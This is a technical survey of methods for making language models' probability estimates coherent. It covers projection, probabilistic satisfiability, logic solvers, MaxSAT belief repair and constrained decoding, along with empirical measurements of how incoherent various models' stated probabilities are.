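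Projection cannot identify which answer was wrong. Yuan and colleagues consider two possibilities for the election. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, moving both answers to 0.45 improves both. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was exactly right and the correction makes it less accurate. The stated numbers are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those numbers must make the same correction. Projection also leaves coherent answers unchanged, however inaccurate they are.

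Predd and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when each event has its own scoring rule, so a system can count errors on one question more heavily than errors on another. If errors on the narrower election question count nine times as much, the repaired probability is 0.49 for both events, and the weighted total still improves in every outcome. But as the weight on one question grows, its answer moves less, and in the limit it doesn't move, so the repair can't improve it.

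The correction also requires a choice of weights. The weights have a clear meaning in one case Hess and Levine describe, where each estimate is a frequency from a known number of independent trials. Weighting each estimate by its number of trials, with a suitable distance, then gives the coherent probabilities that make the observed frequencies most likely. A probability stated by a language model, such as 0.40, has no known number of trials to use as its weight.

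Even with equal weights, the repair depends on the choice of distance. Suppose a model answers the same question twice, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.50. Squared distance gives their average, 0.745. The distance that matches the logarithmic score takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 0.91. Each repair scores better than the original answers under its own scoring rule, whatever the outcome, so the theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

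### Possible outcomes and wrong constraints

In the theorem, "every outcome" means every outcome with a column in $M$. Suppose a model coherently gives candidate A a 0.45 chance of winning, candidate B 0.40, and a third candidate the remaining 0.15. If someone wrongly tells the system that either A or B must win, it will raise their probabilities to 0.525 and 0.475 so that they sum to one. The total squared error of these two probabilities falls if A or B wins, but rises from about 0.36 to 0.50 if the third candidate wins. The theorem does not rule out this increase, because the false constraint leaves the third candidate's win out of $M$.

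Language models can make such mistakes when they write the related questions, so Yuan and colleagues had a second model check the logical relations. It rejected 1 of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 sets of alternatives that were supposed to cover every possibility exactly once. The researchers checked 50 approved groups of each of three kinds by hand and found no errors, though with samples this small the error rate for any one kind could still be as high as 5.8%.

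### When there are too many outcomes

The matrix can also become too large to write down. Thirty yes-or-no questions with no logical relations between them have $2^{30}$ atoms, more than a billion. *Probabilistic satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any distribution over the atoms fits a set of stated probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as testing for coherence. George Boole posed the problem in the nineteenth century, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson brought it to artificial intelligence in 1986 (Finger, 2019, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*).

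Checking the answers in small groups is not enough. Finger gives the example of a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, while the data show each gene in 60% of patients. The theory implies that every patient has at least one gene of any pair, which is possible when each gene occurs in 60% of patients. But the three figures together contradict the theory, because they give an average of 1.8 genes per patient and the theory requires at least two. The Dutch book uses the probabilities of all three genes and all three pairs. For a randomly chosen patient, a bettor pays 60 cents for each of three contracts that pay a dollar if the patient has a given gene. The bettor also sells, for a dollar each, three contracts that pay a dollar if the patient has at least one gene of a given pair. The bettor makes at least 20 cents whichever genes the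 patient has.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case, as with exact inference in Bayesian networks. The problem remains NP-complete even when each statement involves at most two variables, although the ordinary true-or-false version is then easy. Their proof turns the puzzle of whether a map can be coloured with three colours, so that no two neighbouring regions match, into a question about coherence. For each region, the statements "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" each get a probability of one third. The statements that no region has two colours and that no neighbours share a colour get a probability of one.

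If these probabilities are coherent, every outcome with a positive probability gives each region exactly one colour and so solves the puzzle. Conversely, rotating the colours in any solution produces two more solutions, and giving each of the three a probability of one third reproduces all the stated probabilities. A fast test for coherence would therefore solve the colouring puzzle quickly. Projection is at least as hard as testing coherence, because the distance to the nearest coherent point is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

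Finding a suitable distribution is the hard part. Checking one can be easy, because coherent answers to $n$ questions always fit some distribution with at most $n+1$ atoms of positive probability. Practical algorithms use this fact. *Column generation*, the method Finger describes, starts with a few columns of the matrix and repeatedly calls a logic solver to find another that brings the distribution closer to the stated numbers. It never writes out the full matrix, but the search can still take very long in the worst case. Some families of questions are easy, including those where each statement has at most two variables and the links between variables form a tree. Seven yes-or-no questions have at most 128 atoms, few enough to list.

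Repairing many small groups separately therefore takes little computation, but the repaired answers can still contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question. A system that repairs the first answer against the second reports about 0.55 for the first wording. If it then repairs the second answer against the third, it reports about 0.65 for the second wording. The answers to the first two wordings are still about 0.1 apart, as they were before the repair.

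## What can be proved about logic solvers and constrained decoding

Projection repairs conflicting probabilities. Once someone has translated plain statements into formulas, a logic solver can determine exactly whether the statements conflict. Constrained decoding needs no translation because it applies rules to the text as the model writes it, but most of these rules concern only the text's form.

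### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A solver such as Microsoft's Z3 tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the premises and the negated conclusion are together *unsatisfiable*, and the conclusion follows.

A solver is *sound* if every conclusion it reports as proved is true in every situation where the given formulas are true. A proof of soundness shows that each of the solver's inference rules leads only from true formulas to true formulas, so a chain of steps of any length does too. A sound solver may still return "unknown" or run until its time limit, because no program can settle every question in *first-order logic*, the logic of "all" and "some", as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936.

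A solver's guarantee applies to the formulas it is given, not to the original text. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests language models and solvers on legal reasoning, describes the solver's predictions as logically valid "with respect to the provided formalization".

Suppose a guidebook says that some mushrooms in a certain wood are edible, and a walker has picked a mushroom $b$ there. A language model should translate the guidebook's sentence with "there exists" ($\exists$), but it uses "for all" ($\forall$) instead:

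$$\text{Correct: } \exists x\,(\text{Wood}(x)\wedge \text{Edible}(x))\qquad \text{Mistaken: } \forall x\,(\text{Wood}(x)\rightarrow \text{Edible}(x))$$

The solver proves $\text{Edible}(b)$ from the mistaken formula and $\text{Wood}(b)$ in two steps. It first applies the general rule to $b$, which gives "if $b$ is from the wood, $b$ is edible", and then combines this with $\text{Wood}(b)$. Both steps are valid, but the conclusion may be false, because the mushroom the walker is holding may be a death cap. With the correct formula, the solver would have found a counterexample in which some other mushroom is edible and $b$ is not.

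Whether a mistranslation produces a false proof depends on where it occurs. A premise that is too strong, like the one about mushrooms, lets the solver prove too much. A goal that is too strong can leave the solver unable to prove a statement that was true before translation. *FormalRx* (2026) reports a real case where the problem was to prove that some positive whole number $k$ makes $k\cdot 2^n+1$ composite for every positive $n$. The formal version made this claim about all $k$, which is false because $k=1$ and $n=1$ give 3, a prime. No sound prover could prove it, so the mistake would at least show up as a failure.

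A goal that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. In a faithful formal version, some point $x$ satisfies $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every point $y$. Swapping the quantifiers gives a weaker statement, that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y)\le f(x)$. This is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$ itself, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. Later proofs could then cite this trivial fact as if it were the theorem.

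A solver's failure to prove a step is weak evidence too, because people leave out premises that seem obvious and the solver does not fill them in. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) therefore treats a failed step as unverified rather than wrong, and checks it again with all the problem's original premises.

### When the premises contradict each other

Contradictory premises entail every statement. Suppose the formulas include both "$b$ is edible" and "$b$ is not edible". The first implies that either $b$ is edible or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out the first option, so the moon is made of cheese. The solver reaches the same result more directly, because it reports a conclusion as "proved" when no situation makes both the premises and the negated conclusion true. If no situation makes the premises true, every conclusion passes this test.

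A single wrong connective can cause this. In another case from *FormalRx*, a theorem assumes that $n$ numbers are all different. The condition should have been that if positions $i$ and $j$ differ, then the numbers at those positions differ. The formalization used "and" instead of "if … then", so it required every pair of positions to differ, including each position paired with itself. No list of numbers satisfies that assumption, so the theorem would hold with any conclusion.

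A system can catch outright contradictions by testing the premises on their own first, or by testing both a claim and its negation:

| Premises plus the claim | Premises plus its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The claim follows |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The negation follows |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | The premises do not settle the claim |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises contradict each other |

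*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained a small language model to use a solver in this way. On a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the model tested a claim and its negation, each together with the premises, and found both combinations unsatisfiable. It then tested the premises alone and confirmed that they were contradictory. A system that tested only the negation would have reported the claim as proved.

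Some broken formulas pass the consistency check. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) gives a pattern that amounts to "anything inedible is both red and not red". Nothing can be both, so the formula implies that everything is edible. That is consistent, but it proves that any mushroom is edible without using any fact about that mushroom. The paper's filter catches this case because it rejects any proof that leaves a premise unused. It also rejects good arguments that include an irrelevant premise. It would still accept the original mistranslation about the mushrooms in the wood, because that proof uses both premises and the two are consistent.

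### Flipping the cheapest beliefs

A solver that finds a contradiction can usually identify a small group of conflicting formulas, but logic does not determine which of them to give up. One way to choose is to give each formula a weight. The *maximum satisfiability* problem, or MaxSAT, is to find the assignment of true and false that satisfies as many formulas as possible. The weighted version instead minimizes the total weight of the violated formulas. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) explains that some formulas can also be *hard*, meaning every solution must satisfy them, while the *soft* ones carry the weights.

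Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, applied this to a language model's yes-or-no answers. Each answer becomes a soft condition whose weight comes from the model's confidence, and general rules become soft conditions too. In their example, the model answers that a poodle is a dog with confidence 0.9, and the rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. Suppose the model also answers, with confidence 0.6, that a poodle does not have a tail. The three conditions can't all hold, and the solver compares four possibilities:

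| Poodle is a dog | Poodle has a tail | Violated conditions | Cost with rule at 0.8 | Cost with rule at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Tail answer | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| True | False | Rule | 0.8 | **0.5** |
| False | False | Dog answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False | True | Both answers | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The solution with the lowest total penalty flips the tail answer when the rule is at 0.8, but keeps both answers and violates the rule for this poodle when it is at 0.5. The solver is guaranteed to find that solution in each case. The result is certain to obey the rules only if they are hard constraints and can all be satisfied together. A later belief-repair system, described in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), flips answers in the same way and then discards any rule that still conflicts with them.

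The scale of the weights matters as well as their order. Suppose the model also answers, again with confidence 0.6, that a poodle has no fur, and that the rules about tails and fur are hard. Flipping the tail and fur answers overrides a total weight of 1.2, while flipping the dog answer overrides only 0.9, so the solver flips the dog answer and returns that a poodle is not a dog. Now suppose each confidence is the probability that the answer is right, independently of the others. A dog with a tail and fur then has a relative probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, which is four times that of a non-dog with neither, at 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The solver has therefore picked the less likely option. If each answer's weight were the logarithm of its odds, the solver would pick the most probable combination, provided the confidences were calibrated and the answers were independent.

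Kassner and colleagues scaled the model's confidences by a factor tuned on separate data. They gave one weight to most rules and another to rules run in reverse, such as "if it has a tail, it is a dog or a cat or …". They then searched for the two weights that gave the most accurate answers on 1,072 facts about seven plants and animals. The repair therefore depended on correct answers as well as on the rules and the model's confidence.

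MaxSAT resembles projection, but it has no matching theorem about accuracy. In the first poodle example, the solver changes "dog, no tail" to "dog, tail". Suppose the animal is neither a dog nor tailed, which the rule allows. The original pair had one mistake and the repaired pair has two. Projection avoids this by moving both answers partway. If the answers are probabilities of 1 and 0, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 for both, which lowers the total squared error in every outcome the rule permits. True-or-false answers have no halfway point, so a repair has to flip at least one of them completely, which can add a mistake.

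### What masking guarantees

Constrained decoding usually works by *masking*. Before the model picks its next token, the decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $p(v\mid x)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after the text so far, $x$, and $A(x)$ is the set of allowed tokens, the masked probability is:

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{p(v\mid x)}{\sum_{w\in A(x)}p(w\mid x)}\ \text{ if } v\in A(x),\qquad q(v\mid x)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

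The decoder allows a token if some valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token. It allows the end marker only when the text so far is a complete valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) uses these two conditions to prove that every finished output obeys the grammar. The proof holds for any model because it doesn't use the model's probabilities.

But the output may never finish. JSON, a common format for structured data, uses nested braces, and a model can keep opening new ones. Each new brace is legal because the model could still close them all later. If the system cuts the output off at a fixed length before the braces are closed, the result is invalid. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, to the best of their knowledge, the widely used open-source tools and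 OpenAI's API all have this weakness.

Dang and colleagues remove it for rules that a *finite automaton* can check. This is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the output one token at a time. Their algorithm works backwards from the accepting states and marks every state that can reach one in exactly the number of tokens that remain. The mask then allows only tokens that lead to marked states, so the output is always valid when the token budget runs out.

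### Masking differs from conditioning

Masking removes invalid outputs, but it usually also changes the relative probabilities the model assigns to the valid ones. Removing the invalid outputs while keeping those relative probabilities would be *conditioning*, the same operation by which a probabilistic program discards runs that conflict with an observation.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the difference with strings of five binary digits. Under their rule, a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros, while a string starting with 1 can continue in any way. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, so all 32 strings are equally likely. Conditioning keeps the 17 valid strings equally likely, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/17, about 6%.

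The mask allows either first digit, so the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. Each of the other valid strings has a probability of 1/32. The masked model writes 00000 sixteen times as often as any other valid string, although the original model gave them all equal probability.

The mask has no effect on the first digit, which is where the correction belongs. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after the text $x$, would end up with a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for the next token is:

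$$p(v\mid x,\ \text{valid})=p(v\mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Here $xv$ is the text with the new token added. At the start, $h$ is 17/32. If the first digit is 0, $h$ becomes 1/16, because four more zeros must follow. If the first digit is 1, $h$ becomes 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore ½ × (1/16) / (17/32), or 1/17. Masking amounts to treating $h$ as equal for all allowed tokens. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when $h$ is equal for all those tokens.

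In real text, $h$ can vary enormously between tokens. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a code model to complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version of the library no longer had, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking allowed the token `matrix` because some valid names begin with it. Once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask blocked `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. This left `matrix_power` as the most likely continuation, and its probability rose from 0.20% to 57.70%. The exact correction would have lowered the probability of starting with `matrix` from about 60% to 0.55%.

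*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between masking and conditioning by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two methods give to any set of outputs. For Qwen3-8B, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, and reached 0.996, out of a maximum of 1, on sequences of balanced brackets. Without constraints, the model would have written a valid bracket sequence only about once in ten million attempts, so the conditioned probabilities depended almost entirely on the correction that masking omits.

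This kind of distortion matters most when a wrapper uses an answer's frequency as its probability. A system that sampled the five-digit model 1,000 times under the mask would estimate the probability of 00000 at about 50%. Even conditioning would not make the answers accurate, because it preserves the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs, including where those are wrong.

### Why the exact correction is usually out of reach

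The hard part is computing $h$, the sum of the probabilities of all valid continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that must end in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations, and the model can assign each a probability that depends on every earlier token.

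Better algorithms can't avoid this in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves it even for a rule that only fixes the output's length, using the same kind of logic puzzle used to show that inference in Bayesian networks is hard. The proof constructs a model whose next-token probabilities are each quick to compute. The model first writes $m$ random bits, which assign true or false to the puzzle's $m$ statements. If the assignment solves the puzzle, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. The probability of the shorter output length is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$, so computing it exactly would count the solutions.

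Pachet and Roy's proof combines a simple rule with a complicated model. Nie and colleagues instead use a simple model that draws each token independently, and their rule is a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that can nest inside one another like brackets. They prove that computing $h$ is again as hard as counting the solutions of a puzzle.

Some cases are easy. If the rule concerns only how the output begins, the system can write the required opening and let the model continue. If the model and the rule both have a small, fixed number of states, an algorithm can work backwards from the end and compute $h$ for every combination of states. Language models don't meet this condition, because any earlier word can affect the next one. The worst-case results do not rule out good approximations on ordinary text.

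### Ways to approximate conditioning

*Rejection sampling* can be done without knowing $h$. The system samples freely from the model until an output is valid. The accepted outputs follow the conditional distribution exactly. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the expected number of attempts is one divided by the probability that a free output is valid. This is 32/17, or about 1.9, for the five-digit strings, and would be about ten million for Nie and colleagues' brackets.

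*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that reduces the waste without losing exactness. The algorithm records each beginning that it has found to be invalid and subtracts its probability from later draws. If the five-digit model writes 01101, the algorithm rules out everything that starts with 01, a quarter of all strings, and the chance that the next attempt is valid rises from 53% to 71%. The algorithm also uses valid outputs. Once the model has written 00000, the algorithm has found every place where a 1 would have broken the rule, and it never has to reject again. Rejections fall more slowly on realistic tasks. When the researchers generated test files for a database program, the rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. An older method that records only the failures it has encountered sometimes still rejected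 more than 99% after 1,000 samples.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps the mask and corrects for its effect. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for language models, and Loula and colleagues developed it further. The system writes several outputs in parallel, called *particles*. At each step it extends every particle under the mask and multiplies the particle's weight by the share of the model's probability that the mask allowed. It then redraws the set of particles in proportion to their weights, which tends to duplicate high-weight particles and drop low-weight ones.

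The weights cancel the bias of the mask. A particle that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four digits, because the mask blocks a 1 that had probability 1/2. It ends with weight 1/16, while a particle that starts with 1 keeps weight 1. Masking produces the two kinds equally often, so the weighted share of 00000 is (1/16) / (1/16 + 1), or 1/17.

That calculation assumes a large number of particles. With only one, the system has no other weight to compare, and the method reduces to masking. In a simpler variant, *importance sampling*, the system completes all its particles before using the weights to choose one. The probability of 00000 is then 50% with one particle, 28% with two and 7% with ten, compared with the correct 6%. For a real grammar nobody knows the correct figure, and Parys and colleagues object that such methods offer no principled way to decide when to stop.

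The system needs fewer particles if it can estimate $h$ better while it writes. Dang and colleagues train a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler model with a fixed number of states, to imitate the language model. They combine it with the automaton that checks the rule, which gives another hidden Markov model for which $h$ is easy to compute. The system uses this $h$ to choose tokens, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the differences between the imitation and the language model. In their experiments, this approached the correct distribution with significantly fewer particles than masking did. The method works only for rules that a finite automaton can check.

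Özgü and colleagues give up exactness for speed. For each grammar, they sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model, note which are valid, and train a small predictor of $h$ on them. The predictor uses the candidate token and information that the masking software already tracks about its position in the grammar. One version was closer than masking to the conditional distribution on 11 of 14 small grammars, and it took 3.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. The mask stays in place, so every finished output is still valid, but no theorem bounds the error in the probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine how much these corrections improve a model's answers.

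### What a grammar can and cannot keep consistent

Format is the easiest thing to enforce. A finite automaton can require a number between 0 and 1, or one label from a list. A context-free grammar can also match brackets to any depth. Neither can check in general that a program uses only variables already defined, or that it never adds a number to text. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, enforce such rules with a parser that records the variables and their types as the model writes. When the next item must be text, the parser allows only expressions that produce text.

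An automaton can enforce some arithmetic rules on a model's output. If the model gives probabilities to two decimal places, the automaton can force a list of them to sum to one by tracking the running total, which has only 101 possible values. It can also keep a second probability from exceeding the first by storing the first. But a rule that linked ten probabilities in an arbitrary way might require it to store all ten, which could take more than $10^{20}$ states.

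Even when the arithmetic works, the mask resolves a conflict in favour of whatever the model writes first. The incoherent election forecaster gave a probability of 0.40 to a win by at least 1% and 0.50 to a win by at least 5%. Suppose it must now write both numbers in one output, under a mask that keeps the probability of the 5% win from exceeding that of the 1% win. If it starts with the 1% question and writes 0.40, its answer to the 5% question can be at most 0.40. If it starts with the 5% question and writes 0.50, its answer to the 1% question must be at least 0.50. Both outputs are coherent, but they give different probabilities for a win by at least 1% only because the model answered the questions in a different order.

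A fixed grammar also constrains only one output at a time, so keeping separate answers consistent requires a record of earlier ones. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes such a record for questions about a shared set of facts. After each answer, a language model translates the answer's commitments into logic, and a solver checks whether all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a conflicting group and the system repairs it. The solver checks only the translations, so a mistranslated answer can hide a contradiction or create a false one.

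## Measurements of how coherent language models' own probabilities are

A wrapper has more to correct when the model's probabilities conflict badly. These conflicts have become smaller since the GPT-4 era, but their size still varies greatly between models and also depends on how people ask the questions.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half of the pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and the rest concerned politics and society. For each pair, the researchers asked separately for the probabilities of $A$, $B$ and combinations such as "A and B". They then put the answers into sums that should come to zero, including these two:

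$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms tended to stay near zero. Sums with an extra plus term came out too high, as they do when people answer the questions. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

A pull towards 0.5 would explain this pattern. Suppose a model moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 0.5, so that $p$ becomes $0.8p+0.1$. The four added 0.1s cancel in the upper sum, but one is left over in the lower sum, so its total is 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths took the idea from a theory of human judgment, in which people combine a few imagined cases with a starting assumption centred on 0.5. They conjecture that it also applies to language models.

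Such a pull toward 0.5 would not show up in one of the most common coherence tests, which checks whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one. If an event has a probability of 0.2, the pull raises the model's estimate to 0.26 and lowers its estimate for the negation from 0.8 to 0.74. The two still sum to one, so a model can pass every test on negations and be incoherent elsewhere.

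In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that human participants had already done. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly one. But it sometimes rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts, or "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested five more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. In English, they rated "A and B" as more likely than $A$ in at most 10% of cases, and three of the five never did. But on dose-response questions, where the probability should move in one direction as a quantity increases, 28% to 33% of comparisons went the wrong way. The rule about "A and B" is a textbook example, so models may have learned it without learning to keep their probabilities consistent in general.

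### Fifteen models on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested all the relations within a set of questions at once by calculating the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025 and gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. Dividing the next day's return into four ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models answered a separate question about each. The researchers collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, using many versions of the prompt.

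The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, so making Mistral's answers coherent would typically mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS, the change would be about 0.2 points, which is small but far more than rounding could produce.

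Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because next-day returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster can score only slightly better than the rest. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy scores. The correlation does not mean that repairing a model's answers would help much. For a profit of 0.002, the largest Brier improvement that projection can guarantee is 0.000004.

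Questions that linked two stocks or two days exposed more incoherence. Adding questions to a list can only raise the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. In the linked lists, four joint questions about both stocks covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The other lists spread the joint questions over different events. Linking raised GPT-OSS's average profit by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 in a similar comparison for two days. The increase is partly due to the design, since a linked list contains an extra equation that the answers can violate. But real questions about a company or an election are often linked in this way.

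Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold. These were short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS significantly less coherent. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one saying that the person's gut feeling was around 70%. The gut-feeling note accompanied all 14 questions, including pairs of opposites, so moving every answer towards 70% would make the set incoherent.

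Giving the model a table of how often past returns fell in each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it to count those frequencies itself and start from them made its answers much less coherent, possibly because it had to count again in every session and sometimes miscounted. A news headline about the company also made the answers less coherent. All these prompt experiments covered only stock returns and used only GPT-OSS, which the researchers chose partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials.

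### Direct answers and decomposed answers

Potash tested the calculation at the heart of many wrappers, the law of total probability. One item asks whether a textile plant will close. The model reads reports from several newspapers, along with their track records, and must judge whether one of them, the *Gazette*, is a careful or a careless source. The correct answers are a 0.258 chance that the *Gazette* is careful, a 0.114 chance of closure if it is, and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Together they give:

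$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$$

A coherent model would also answer 0.307 when asked directly about the closure. Every item had an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

Potash measured the gap between the direct and the decomposed answer in *log-odds*, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

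A gap can arise because answers change with the wording of the question or because they consistently lean in one direction. Potash separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the three gaps are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, so the answers are unstable but don't lean in either direction. If the gaps are +0.35, +0.30 and +0.25, the direct answer is too high to match the decomposed one in every wording. Potash calls the variation between wordings *rewording noise* and the part that stays the same across them *persistent* incoherence.

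The calculation has to allow for chance. If $\bar r_i$ is the average gap on item $i$ over the three wordings and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the persistent part is:

$$\sqrt{\text{average of }\bar r_i^{\,2}-\sigma^2/3}$$

If the quantity under the root is negative, the estimate is zero. Without the subtraction, a perfectly coherent model with noise of 0.53 would appear to have a persistent incoherence of about 0.31.

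| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Decomposed answer closer to the truth when the gap exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2 of 2 cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 38% of 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 50% of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 64% of 25 |
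| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 50% of 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 28% of 32 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about two percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent incoherence was more than twice GLM's. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases. Only Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol had persistent incoherence clearly above zero.

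The persistent errors mostly differed from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers would not remove them. The small overall difference between direct and decomposed answers also varied by model. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

When an item stated every number and the calculation was short, the gaps almost vanished, and no model's average exceeded 0.055 in any group of such items. But other items asked about a claim with several linked parts, each reported by sources of varying reliability. Even with all the probabilities given, the average gap on these items was 0.38 for Haiku and 0.23 for Grok, though only 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When words such as "usually" replaced the numbers, Haiku's gap rose to 0.80. Wrappers usually have to work with verbal evidence like this.

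A wrapper that always reports the decomposed answer would have helped some models and harmed others. Where the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the decomposed answer was closer to the truth on 64% of Gemini's items, and using it would have cut the average error from 1.68 to 1.25 log-odds. For Haiku it would have raised the error from 0.89 to 1.41, and for DeepSeek from 0.75 to 1.09. DeepSeek's component errors were mainly in the probabilities of the cases, such as whether a source was careful, rather than in the probability of the event in each case. Over all the items, the decomposed answer was closer to the truth less than half the time for every model.

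Decomposing a question can fix a model's mistake. Potash gave the models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. That rate is too high because technicians had mostly chosen slow charging for batteries from the older line, which did better with it. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were exactly right, and combining them gives the correct answer, 0.605.

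Larger gaps came with larger errors, partly because two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less, depending on the model.

Longer reasoning did not reliably make models more coherent. The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent. Comparisons between models are less certain because they ran at different effort settings.

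### How the question format changes the answer

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. Li, He and Li (2026) tested it in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. When the researchers asked which label applied, Jev's three probabilities always summed to one. When they asked about each label separately, the three "yes" probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and the sum exceeded one on 159 of the 160 items.

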